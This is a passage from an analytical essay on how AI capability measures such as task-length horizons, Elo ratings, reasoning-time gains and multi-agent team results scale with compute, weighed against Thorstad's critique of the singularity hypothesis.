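Progress on a test of single steps seems to be stalling, yet each row allows a task roughly ten times as long as the one before. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use a version of this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. They calculate that the length of task a model can complete could keep doubling even if accuracy improves by less each time.

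This answers people who judge progress by percentage points of accuracy, but it doesn't by itself make slow progress fast. The length of task a model can complete is roughly proportional to one divided by its error rate, so it grows by the same factor as the error rate falls. If the error rate were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, quadrupling compute each year would lengthen tasks by only 7% a year. With an exponent of −0.15, it would lengthen them by 23%.

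To match the seven-month doubling that Sinha and colleagues cite for the length of software tasks, the error rate would have to fall by about 70% a year. That would require an exponent of about 0.86 if compute grows fourfold a year, and about 0.48 even if effective compute grows twelvefold. Either the error rate on such tasks falls with compute much faster than test loss does, or something else contributes, such as training on the tasks themselves or using more compute while the model answers. And if some fraction of errors is irreducible, the length of tasks that models can complete can't keep growing. With a floor of one error per thousand steps, no model would have even odds of completing a task longer than 693 steps.

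Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolates the ability to carry out steps reliably. They tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

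Almost all the models performed the first step nearly perfectly, but even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the gains from size didn't seem to diminish. The team declined to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes. The experiment is weaker evidence about compute than the experiments on test loss, because it compared finished models of different sizes rather than varying training compute alone.

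Its clearest result, that the models became less accurate as the task went on, counts against the simple formula. To find out why, the researchers changed the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns. At the hundredth turn, models made more errors when the record contained more errors, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. For the others, a low error rate at the first step did not reliably predict how long a task they could complete, because one mistake made the next more likely.

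In real work, the formula can also be too pessimistic, because a programmer or a program can notice a mistake and fix it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success does not account for self-correction.

### Whether AI agents have a half-life

The same formula works with minutes instead of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied it to results from METR. This research organisation tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled human. Ord assumed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a skilled human, which gives the agent a half-life. If it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, it would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

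If an agent's failure rate is constant, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system at the time, METR's figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the 80% lengths are four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths across models, whereas a constant failure rate implies about three times.

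In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another analyst had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, with a parameter *k* that is 1 if the failure rate stays constant, below 1 if it falls during a task and above 1 if it rises. The estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. AI agents had improved over the years by failing less often at every stage of a task, with little change in *k*.

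However, a curve drawn across many tasks can't show how the failure rate changes within a single task. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one. It completes many short tasks of both kinds, but nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy, so its success rate falls more and more slowly as tasks get longer. The failure rate appears to decline although it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

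*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses repeated attempts to test whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, an agent should be as likely to succeed on both of two attempts at a task as on one attempt at a task twice as long, even when some tasks are harder than others. In one release of METR's data, the five leading models succeeded on both attempts more often than this predicts, which suggests that failure rates rise during a task. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which the data can't confirm. Tasks whose difficulty doesn't closely match their length could produce the same pattern.

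How much longer the tasks become with more training compute depends on whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. If more compute cuts the failure rate tenfold at every point in a task, and that rate is constant, the task length at which an agent has even odds of success grows tenfold. It grows about 46-fold if the rate falls during the task with *k* at 0.6, but only about threefold if the rate rises with *k* at 2. Researchers don't yet know which of these cases describes current agents.

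### Training compute and strength at board games

Board games avoid some of these problems, because researchers can vary the compute used to train programs and then have the programs play each other. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect opposite edges of the board. He used the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, in which a program learns by playing against itself. A program's rating rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, then levelled off as its play approached perfection.

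That is about twice the slope Thompson and colleagues found for chess. A gain of 500 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by 18, so the odds grew slightly faster than compute. Jones's rule of thumb was that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two games in three.

Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found a weaker relation in 2022 when they applied the same method to Connect Four and Pentago, two games that players win by lining up pieces. In both games, playing strength, which determines the odds of winning, followed a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.55. Doubling the compute therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.5. If compute quadrupled every year, the odds would slightly more than double each year.

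These controlled experiments give the most favourable results for the view that exponential growth in compute can produce exponential growth in performance. However, they used small games with fixed rules and unlimited practice, and players trained by a single method. As with Stockfish, matches between such similar players may exaggerate the differences between them.

Jones also varied the size of the board, from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a thousandfold increase in compute adds only three or four rows to the largest board the players can master. In the same experiment, the odds of winning grow roughly in proportion to compute, while the size of the largest board the players can master grows with the logarithm of compute.

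## Spending compute on longer thinking, speed and copies

A trained model also needs compute each time it runs, and a laboratory can choose how to use this inference compute. Suppose its chips run 100 copies of a model, and each copy takes a minute to answer a question. With ten times the compute, the laboratory could let every copy think ten times as long, have every copy answer in six seconds, or run 1,000 copies. Longer thinking may improve the answers, while the other two options produce the same answers sooner or more answers at once. Speed is the hardest to increase. A model writes its tokens one after another, so adding chips speeds up a single copy only to a point.

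### Longer thinking

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute. The horizontal axes have no numbers, but both are logarithmic and cover a roughly hundredfold range, and the points lie close to straight lines.

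The table gives Ord's readings of these charts and of a later one for o3, the model that followed o1. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Compute that increased | Increase | Accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase | Exponent for the odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 points | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 17 points | 0.3 |
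| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 16 points | 0.3 |

As with chess ratings, the shape of the trend depends on the unit. The same results look logarithmic in percentage points and like a power law in odds. Between 20% and 80% accuracy, the two fits never differ by more than two percentage points, so we can't tell from the inference chart which is right. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, and Ord takes the straight lines to be the middle of an S-curve. If the odds keep following a power law, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% would take about four times as much inference compute.

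Ord finds a similar slope for inference compute in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and in several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. But some models level off below 80% on some tests, and others improve more slowly.

He also finds that most of the improvement from the first reasoning models came from longer thinking. Reinforcement learning made answers somewhat better at a fixed length, but it helped more by letting the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared training to a person's schooling and inference to their time on the job. An early version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes.

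A company pays for training once, but it pays for thinking time at every use. Ord estimates that thinking 1,000 times as long is worth about as much as 100 times the compute in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. That much pre-training would produce a larger model that costs perhaps ten times as much to run per token, so longer thinking is still about 100 times as expensive per use as running the larger model. If a company used longer thinking to get the benefit of 10,000 times the pre-training compute, work that might have cost a dollar an hour would cost $10,000 an hour.

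Ord concludes that inference scaling gives a model more time to solve a problem rather than increasing its intelligence. That seems too strong, because earlier models gained much less from extra time, and the ability to think productively for 30 times as long is itself an improvement. But once a model has this ability, giving it still more time resembles giving a student more time on an exam.

Reinforcement learning gives weaker returns. By the slopes in the table, a tenfold increase in its compute helps about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. Ord estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. By October 2025, companies had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold. This at most doubled the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Another millionfold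 increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

A developer can divide its compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. If each adds a fixed gain per doubling, the best split is in proportion to those gains. Tremlett and Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, give an illustrative ratio of 3:1:2. Ord expects compute to contribute perhaps half as much to progress as it has since 2020, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+", though he allows that some new way of using compute could prevent this. He also notes that reinforcement learning mainly improves abilities that developers can check automatically, so test scores may overstate how much models have improved at everything else.

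### Repeated attempts at one problem

A laboratory can also use inference compute to have a model attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten attempts and 99.5% with fifty.

On a test whose problems vary widely in difficulty, the gains come more slowly. Suppose the problems fall into three groups of equal size, and the model needs about 10 attempts per problem in the first group, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets the model solve roughly one more group, so the number of solved problems rises with the logarithm of compute.

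Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. That is easy for a formal proof or a program with thorough tests. Without such a check, one option is to choose the most common answer. But if 10% of attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, more attempts make it more likely that the wrong answer will be chosen. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that an early study of sampling and voting found steady but modest gains with up to 40 agents. An agent here is a copy of a model that can take actions, such as searching the web or editing files, as well as answer questions.

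*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading agents with longer runs and repeated attempts on a benchmark that mixes search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Neither method gave consistent, meaningful gains. With longer runs, performance levelled off or even fell. Repeated attempts helped little because it was hard to tell good attempts from bad ones, a problem termed the "verification gap" in the paper.

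These results are evidence against treating the o1 chart as a general law. An AIME problem contains all the information needed to solve it and has a short answer that is easy to score, whereas an agent searching for information can follow a false lead for a long time. The tested agents included GPT-5, released in August 2025. Newer models may make better use of long runs.

### The argument from copies

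When copies work on separate problems, these difficulties don't reduce the total work they do. That total grows in proportion to compute, even though no copy becomes more intelligent.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised an objection to Thorstad on this basis. Replying to Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, one commenter argued that the best case for something like a singularity depends on the price of a year's work by the equivalent of a human researcher, not on an analysis of intelligence. If AI research lowers that price fast enough, the amount of effective research could grow hyperbolically. The commenter conceded that this wouldn't establish that machines will be orders of magnitude smarter than people. But for practical purposes, it might be enough for AI systems to do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people.

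Harris (2024) also summarised Thorstad's paper for the forum in *Summary*, and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI made a similar argument in reply. Sevilla's key assumption is that AI labour is accumulable, meaning an economy can turn its output into more AI workers. A company that doubles its income could buy twice as many chips, but it can't double the human population. Sevilla argued that if AI can also do most useful work, standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas become much harder to find.

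Thorstad answered that his paper is about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that he doesn't consider diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, saw no clear distinction between the two kinds of singularity, since economists generally regard technological innovation as the main source of long-term growth. Harris doubted that the argument supports the stronger forms of the singularity hypothesis, because an AI could automate most human work without being intelligent enough to overpower humanity.

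With this reply, Thorstad can keep his conclusion about the general intelligence of artificial agents, since a million copies of an average programmer are not a superintelligent agent. But a sublinear relation between compute and intelligence doesn't limit how many copies can run on a given amount of compute, and those copies could work on better AI. To rule out rapid progress by this route, he would have to rely on his other reasons, such as bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

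Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate continued and each copy of an AI system still needed the same compute, the chips sold in a quarter five years from now could run almost 100 times as many copies as those sold in a quarter today.

In the thread under Harris's summary, Ryan Greenblatt assumed, for a discussion with economists, that human-level thought at human speed takes a tenth of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and that it can also run at five times that speed. A million H100s could then do the thinking of ten million people, either as ten million copies at human speed or as two million at five times human speed.

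### Whether research effort is proportional to the number of copies

Separate questions are easy to divide among copies because the answers don't have to fit together, but research may be harder to divide. The disagreement can be stated in terms of an exponent, γ, where research effort is proportional to the number of copies raised to the power γ. With a thousand times as many copies, effort rises by a factor of a thousand if γ is 1, but only by a factor of about 32 if γ is 0.5.

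The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who wrote a defence of the singularity hypothesis with Tom Davidson of Forethought, thinks γ is approximately 1. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that doubling ChatGPT's thinking time or training time doesn't make its results twice as good, and that OpenAI's charts show accuracy rising linearly only when compute grows exponentially. The critic added that copies of an AI are identical, unlike human researchers, who differ in their ideas, training and backgrounds.

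Kirk-Giannini replied that the charts measure accuracy on a single task, while copied researchers would work on many tasks in parallel. He imagined a talented machine-learning researcher called Ava and compared making *n* copies of her with hiring *n* more engineers. The copies would bring no new ideas or training, but they could come to specialise, because engineers often retrain and have new ideas. New hires, by contrast, come from a limited pool of talent, so a company that keeps hiring will have to accept weaker candidates.

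The critic agreed that a few copies of Ava would increase output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. A company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her biases and blind spots, and science often advances through disagreement between different people. The critic also doubted that five copies of ChatGPT would produce research ideas five times as good.

Kirk-Giannini is right that the o1 charts don't measure the returns to copying. But his comparison with hiring supports a weaker claim than that research effort grows almost in proportion to the number of copies (γ close to 1). Even if copies of Ava are better than new hires, a company that doubles its staff doesn't necessarily double its research effort, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

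Averaging the copies' estimates helps less when they share blind spots, because their mistakes are more alike. Averaging 100 estimates with independent errors reduces the typical error by 90%. If the estimates share half the variance of their errors, averaging any number of them reduces the typical error by less than 30%. Training copies on different material, or using several different models, could make their errors less alike, but the systems would then be less like the identical copies in the thought experiment.

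The critic's point about ideas is strongest when only the best idea matters. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas improves the best one by less than the previous increase did. But much of AI research consists of testing many small improvements, and if several of them work, their benefits can add up. The benefit of more copies to such research is more nearly proportional to their number, provided there is enough compute to run the tests.

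### Dividing one task among many agents

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster several processors can finish a fixed job than one can. If a share *p* of the work can be done in parallel and the rest must be done in sequence, *N* processors can finish at most 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*) times as fast as one.

| Share of work that can be done in parallel | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Upper limit |
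|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Amdahl's law assumes that workers lose no time coordinating. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested the law by assigning parts of coding tasks to teams of agents in advance and comparing their completion times with a single agent's. Teams gained the most speed on tasks with independent parts, less on tasks with some dependencies, and almost none on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Even on the most divisible tasks, their speedup was significantly below the limit set by the law.

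The limit applies to finishing a fixed job faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which describes using extra processors to do more work in the same time. By that measure, adding copies can remain useful long after it stops speeding up any single project.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinating agent scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8%, compared with 34.6% for the best kind of team and 17.0% for a team whose agents didn't communicate. Results for web research and office tasks varied with the kind of team, and in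 software engineering every kind did slightly worse than a single agent.

Records of the agents' work help explain the contrast. In Minecraft, a single agent built a stone wall by looking up the recipe, putting the materials in place and crafting it. A team of three assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. In financial analysis, a team could search several sources at once, while a single agent had to search them one after another.

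The experiment gave teams and single agents equal total compute, so each member of a team could do less. This is a fair comparison of ways to organise the same compute, but it doesn't measure the effect of using more compute to run more agents. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time.

Other experiments varied the number of agents. In *OSC* (2025), agents discussed how to respond to written instructions, and a judge compared their responses with a reference model's. Groups of two agents won 72.3% of comparisons, groups of six won 81.4% and groups of ten won 77.5%. The review of debate experiments likewise cites several studies in which performance peaked at three or four agents. It also describes a system with more than a thousand agents whose performance grew logarithmically, although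 Kim and colleagues describe the growth as logistic, meaning it eventually levels off.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found almost no change in quality between 8 and 64 agents, or between 64 and 256 in a separate series. But 64 agents used only 12% more tokens than 8, and about 45% of the agents in the largest team chose to do nothing. So the experiment is better evidence that the extra agents were unnecessary for these tasks than that extra compute was wasted.

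*AgentsNet* (2025) tested networks of agents on problems they could solve only by passing messages, such as agreeing on a leader. As the networks grew from 20 to 100 agents, success fell to nearly zero. Each added agent also made the problem larger, so the result shows how hard coordination can become, but doesn't measure how much extra agents contribute to a fixed task.

Software projects are closer to the work that AI researchers do. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) cites a case in which 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, and the copies used it to build a working version of the Linux kernel. This shows that copies can cooperate on a large project, but not how much a single copy could have done with the same compute.

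*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compares single agents with teams. On the chardet project, one agent's code passed 3.5% of the tests and a four-agent team's passed 31.7%, at 2.8 times the cost. On another project, babel, spending almost seven times as much raised the result only from 0.3% to 1.2%. On a third, one agent had already passed every test. In a separate example, a team of eight changed more files than smaller teams did, but the managing agent divided the work less carefully, and the extra activity didn't lead to steady progress.

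How developers divide the work matters because program files depend on one another. If a file uses code from ten others and different agents write them all at the same time, the parts might not fit in ten places. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) found that spreading the work widely across a team of agents was the fastest of the existing methods it compared, but passed the fewest tests, fewer even than having agents work in sequence. Grouping closely connected files cut the time by 45 to 52% compared with working in sequence and also improved the results. When nearly every file depended on every other, the method put them all in one group and lost its advantage.

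Greater speed helps with the sequential work that extra copies can't divide. In a project where 90% of the work can be done in parallel, 100 copies can finish at most about nine times as fast as one. If each copy also ran five times as fast, as in Greenblatt's scenario, they could finish up to 46 times as fast as one copy at the original speed. These gains apply only to the time spent thinking and writing, because a faster researcher must still wait as long for a clinical trial or for another model's training to finish.

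## Frontier AI systems: computing power against measured capability

Developers of the leading AI systems use extra compute for both training and longer reasoning, and they also keep improving their algorithms. The combined result is hard to track over several years with any one benchmark, because models tend to reach the top of its scale within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Two measures cover longer periods. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, and METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

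### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI computes the ECI from 41 benchmarks. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. It predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

This is the logistic curve of item response theory with an added slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer then adjusts all the numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The method can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

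The paper sets the scale's arbitrary zero and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and the published index rescales the results to larger numbers. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number", which has meaning only when converted back into expected scores. For example, a version of GPT-5 nano with an index of 138.8 solved 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while a version of GPT-5 mini with an index of 142.0 solved 19%. The odds of success were thus 2.7 times as high for the model that scored about three points higher on the index. The same difference in index would change the odds less on a benchmark with a gentler slope.

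A single number can't describe every model well. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than the method predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. The index also depends on which benchmarks exist, and many of those in the paper test mathematics and reasoning.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current suite contains 228 software tasks. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, several engineers attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, METR used an expert's figure. Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times without help.

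For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> *t*

Each doubling of the human time lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by β. Success and failure are equally likely when log<sub>2</sub> *t* equals α/β, so the time horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>.

Under this formula, the horizon, like Epoch AI's index, is based on ability measured on a logistic scale. Epoch AI publishes a position on such a scale, whereas METR uses the position as an exponent, so the horizon grows exponentially if α/β rises by the same amount every year. The method does not guarantee exponential growth, because METR estimates each horizon without using the system's release date. If ability had risen more and more slowly on the logistic scale, the horizon would have grown more slowly than an exponential.

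### The same models on both measures

The index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 150.0 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Between the same two models, the horizon in METR's January 2026 table rose from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes. That 61-fold increase is almost six doublings, so the index rose about four points for each doubling of the horizon. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which would raise the index's gain to at most 4.3 points per doubling.

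*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests the connection on more models. The capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and the fitted formula is

horizon in minutes = e<sup>3.69*C* − 4.58</sup>

| Model | Capability in the paper | Horizon from the formula | Horizon in METR's January 2026 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
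| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

The paper used some of METR's models to find the formula, so this agreement is not an independent test. But it shows how the same progress can look linear on one measure and exponential on the other. The capability of the leading models has risen by about 0.55 units a year, which the formula converts into a horizon 7.6 times as long. The change of pace in 2024 also appears on both measures. The capability trend became almost twice as steep that spring, and METR saw signs that the horizon's doubling time had shortened from seven months to four.

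The correspondence is not exact, because doubling the horizon does not always take the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve that all the AI systems share. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the six doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell within the easier range of 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did on all 12 scores they used.

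Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's underlying ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's original chart. METR's published horizons may therefore track general ability at software tasks more faithfully than they track minutes of human work. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

### Whether the time horizon meets Thorstad's demand

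Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. The best candidate so far is the time horizon, which has a natural zero and no upper limit. By METR's figures, it grew roughly 29,000-fold, from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos in spring 2026.

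METR's original study found that an exponential fitted the growth in leading models' horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which offers a competing hypothesis, reports that the exponential accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons. That percentage makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because METR fitted the trend to estimated horizons as if they were exact, ignoring their uncertainty.

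The most serious objection is that all the tasks in METR's suite involve software. The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well on that suite, but Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that it predicts success poorly on tasks about understanding videos. They also cite a study that found a weak relation across a broad range of economically useful tasks. One can still calculate a horizon for a system that fails at many short tasks and succeeds at many long ones, but that horizon is a poor guide to what the system can do. Exponential growth in the software horizon is therefore not yet evidence of exponential growth in general ability.

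Critics also object that a 50% success rate is too low for most real work. Horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter. If METR's curve also holds at very high success rates, which is doubtful, a system with a 50% horizon of sixteen hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long would have a 99% horizon of roughly five minutes, about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon.

This greatly reduces the practical value of a given horizon, but it affects the trend less. If the slope β stays the same from model to model, the horizon at any given success rate is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double equally fast. A system with a two-hour horizon can also do many two-hour tasks fairly reliably and fails at many others nearly every time, rather than having an even chance at each. When an AI attempted the same task several times, the attempts all had the same outcome in 83%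 of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that Nguyen and Fithian would expect if the attempts were independent.

METR's tasks are now too short to measure the strongest models reliably. The longest take people about 30 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Its chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Epoch AI's index continues, and reached 167 in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At four points per doubling of the time horizon, that score would correspond to a horizon of more than 60 hours, but nobody has measured one that long. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve relating the time a task takes people to its difficulty for AI could be unusually flat or steep beyond the present range.

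With these limits, METR's time horizon meets Thorstad's demand as he worded it, at least for software and until spring 2026. METR gets the exponential by using a linear measure of ability as an exponent, but there is an independent reason to prefer its units, because people already plan projects and pay wages by hours of work.

The horizon is much weaker evidence that intelligence itself has grown by orders of magnitude, because a person who can carry out a month-long project is not 160 times as intelligent as one who can manage only an hour's work.

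### The exponents that the trends imply

If the horizon follows a power law in compute, one can estimate the exponent by dividing the logarithm of the horizon's annual growth factor by the logarithm of compute's. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, or grew about 3.4-fold a year. Training compute grew about fivefold a year, and effective compute grew about twelvefold by the figures Ord uses. The last two rows of the table assume that the horizon doubles every four months, as it may have done since 2024.

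| Period | Measure of compute | Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of horizon | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Training compute | 5-fold | 3.4-fold | 0.76 |
| 2019 to 2025 | Effective compute | 12-fold | 3.4-fold | 0.5 |
| Since 2024 | Training compute | 5-fold | 8-fold | 1.3 |
| Since 2024 | Effective compute | 12-fold | 8-fold | 0.8 |

An exponent of 1.3 would mean that the horizon has recently grown proportionally faster than training compute, the opposite of what Thorstad expects. But none of these exponents isolates the effect of compute, because any two quantities that grow exponentially will give some exponent, whether or not one causes the other.

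Some of the growth attributed to training compute in the first and third rows comes from better algorithms. Using effective compute corrects for this, but the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that progress at two- to sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this range gives exponents between 0.36 and 0.53 for the longer period.

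Longer thinking has also helped since 2024, and neither measure of compute includes it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that when GPT-6 Astra has to answer without writing out its reasoning, its 50% horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos. The two figures come from different tasks, so their ratio is only a rough guide to how much longer thinking helps. The result also shows that longer thinking isn't the whole explanation, since researchers using data up to April 2026 had predicted that horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

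One can't calculate even a rough exponent for the newest systems. The leading companies don't publish the training compute of their closed 2026 models, and METR's task suite can't measure those models' time horizons.

### Separating compute from algorithms

Developers sometimes release a model in several sizes, all trained with the same methods. Comparing these models holds the algorithms roughly constant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by 0.168 units each time compute is multiplied by e. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.39 units, or about nine points on the published index.

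At that slope, fivefold growth in training compute adds 0.27 units a year. The paper attributes another 0.3 units a year to better algorithms, equivalent to a sixfold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Together, these roughly match the leading models' actual improvement of 0.55 units a year. But how much each contributes is very uncertain. The three Llama generations have slopes from 0.12 to 0.20, and the estimates of algorithmic progress range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

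Combining the slope with the formula for the horizon turns the logarithmic relation into a power law. The horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.62 (3.69 × 0.168), and this exponent ranges from 0.44 to 0.74 across the three generations.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made a more direct estimate from the Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They plotted the horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, and found a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. Its slope gives an exponent of about 0.45. They converted some of the horizons from benchmark scores and estimated the rest with a less careful procedure than METR usually uses. The largest models also fell somewhat below the line, so the exponent may decline as compute grows.

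Doubling the horizon takes 4.7 times as much compute if the exponent is 0.45, and 3.1 times as much if it is 0.62. If training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms stopped improving, the horizon would still double about every 12 months in the first case and every 8 months in the second. These returns are sublinear, as Thorstad says, but far from logarithmic.

They are also better than one would expect from test loss. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain the power law with Sinha and colleagues' formula, in which halving the error rate at each step doubles the horizon. But they calculate that halving the error rate would take about 90 times the compute under the 2022 scaling law, so doubling the horizon should take that much too. The Llama and Qwen models needed only three to five times the compute, so the explanation accounts for the shape of the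 curve but not its steepness.

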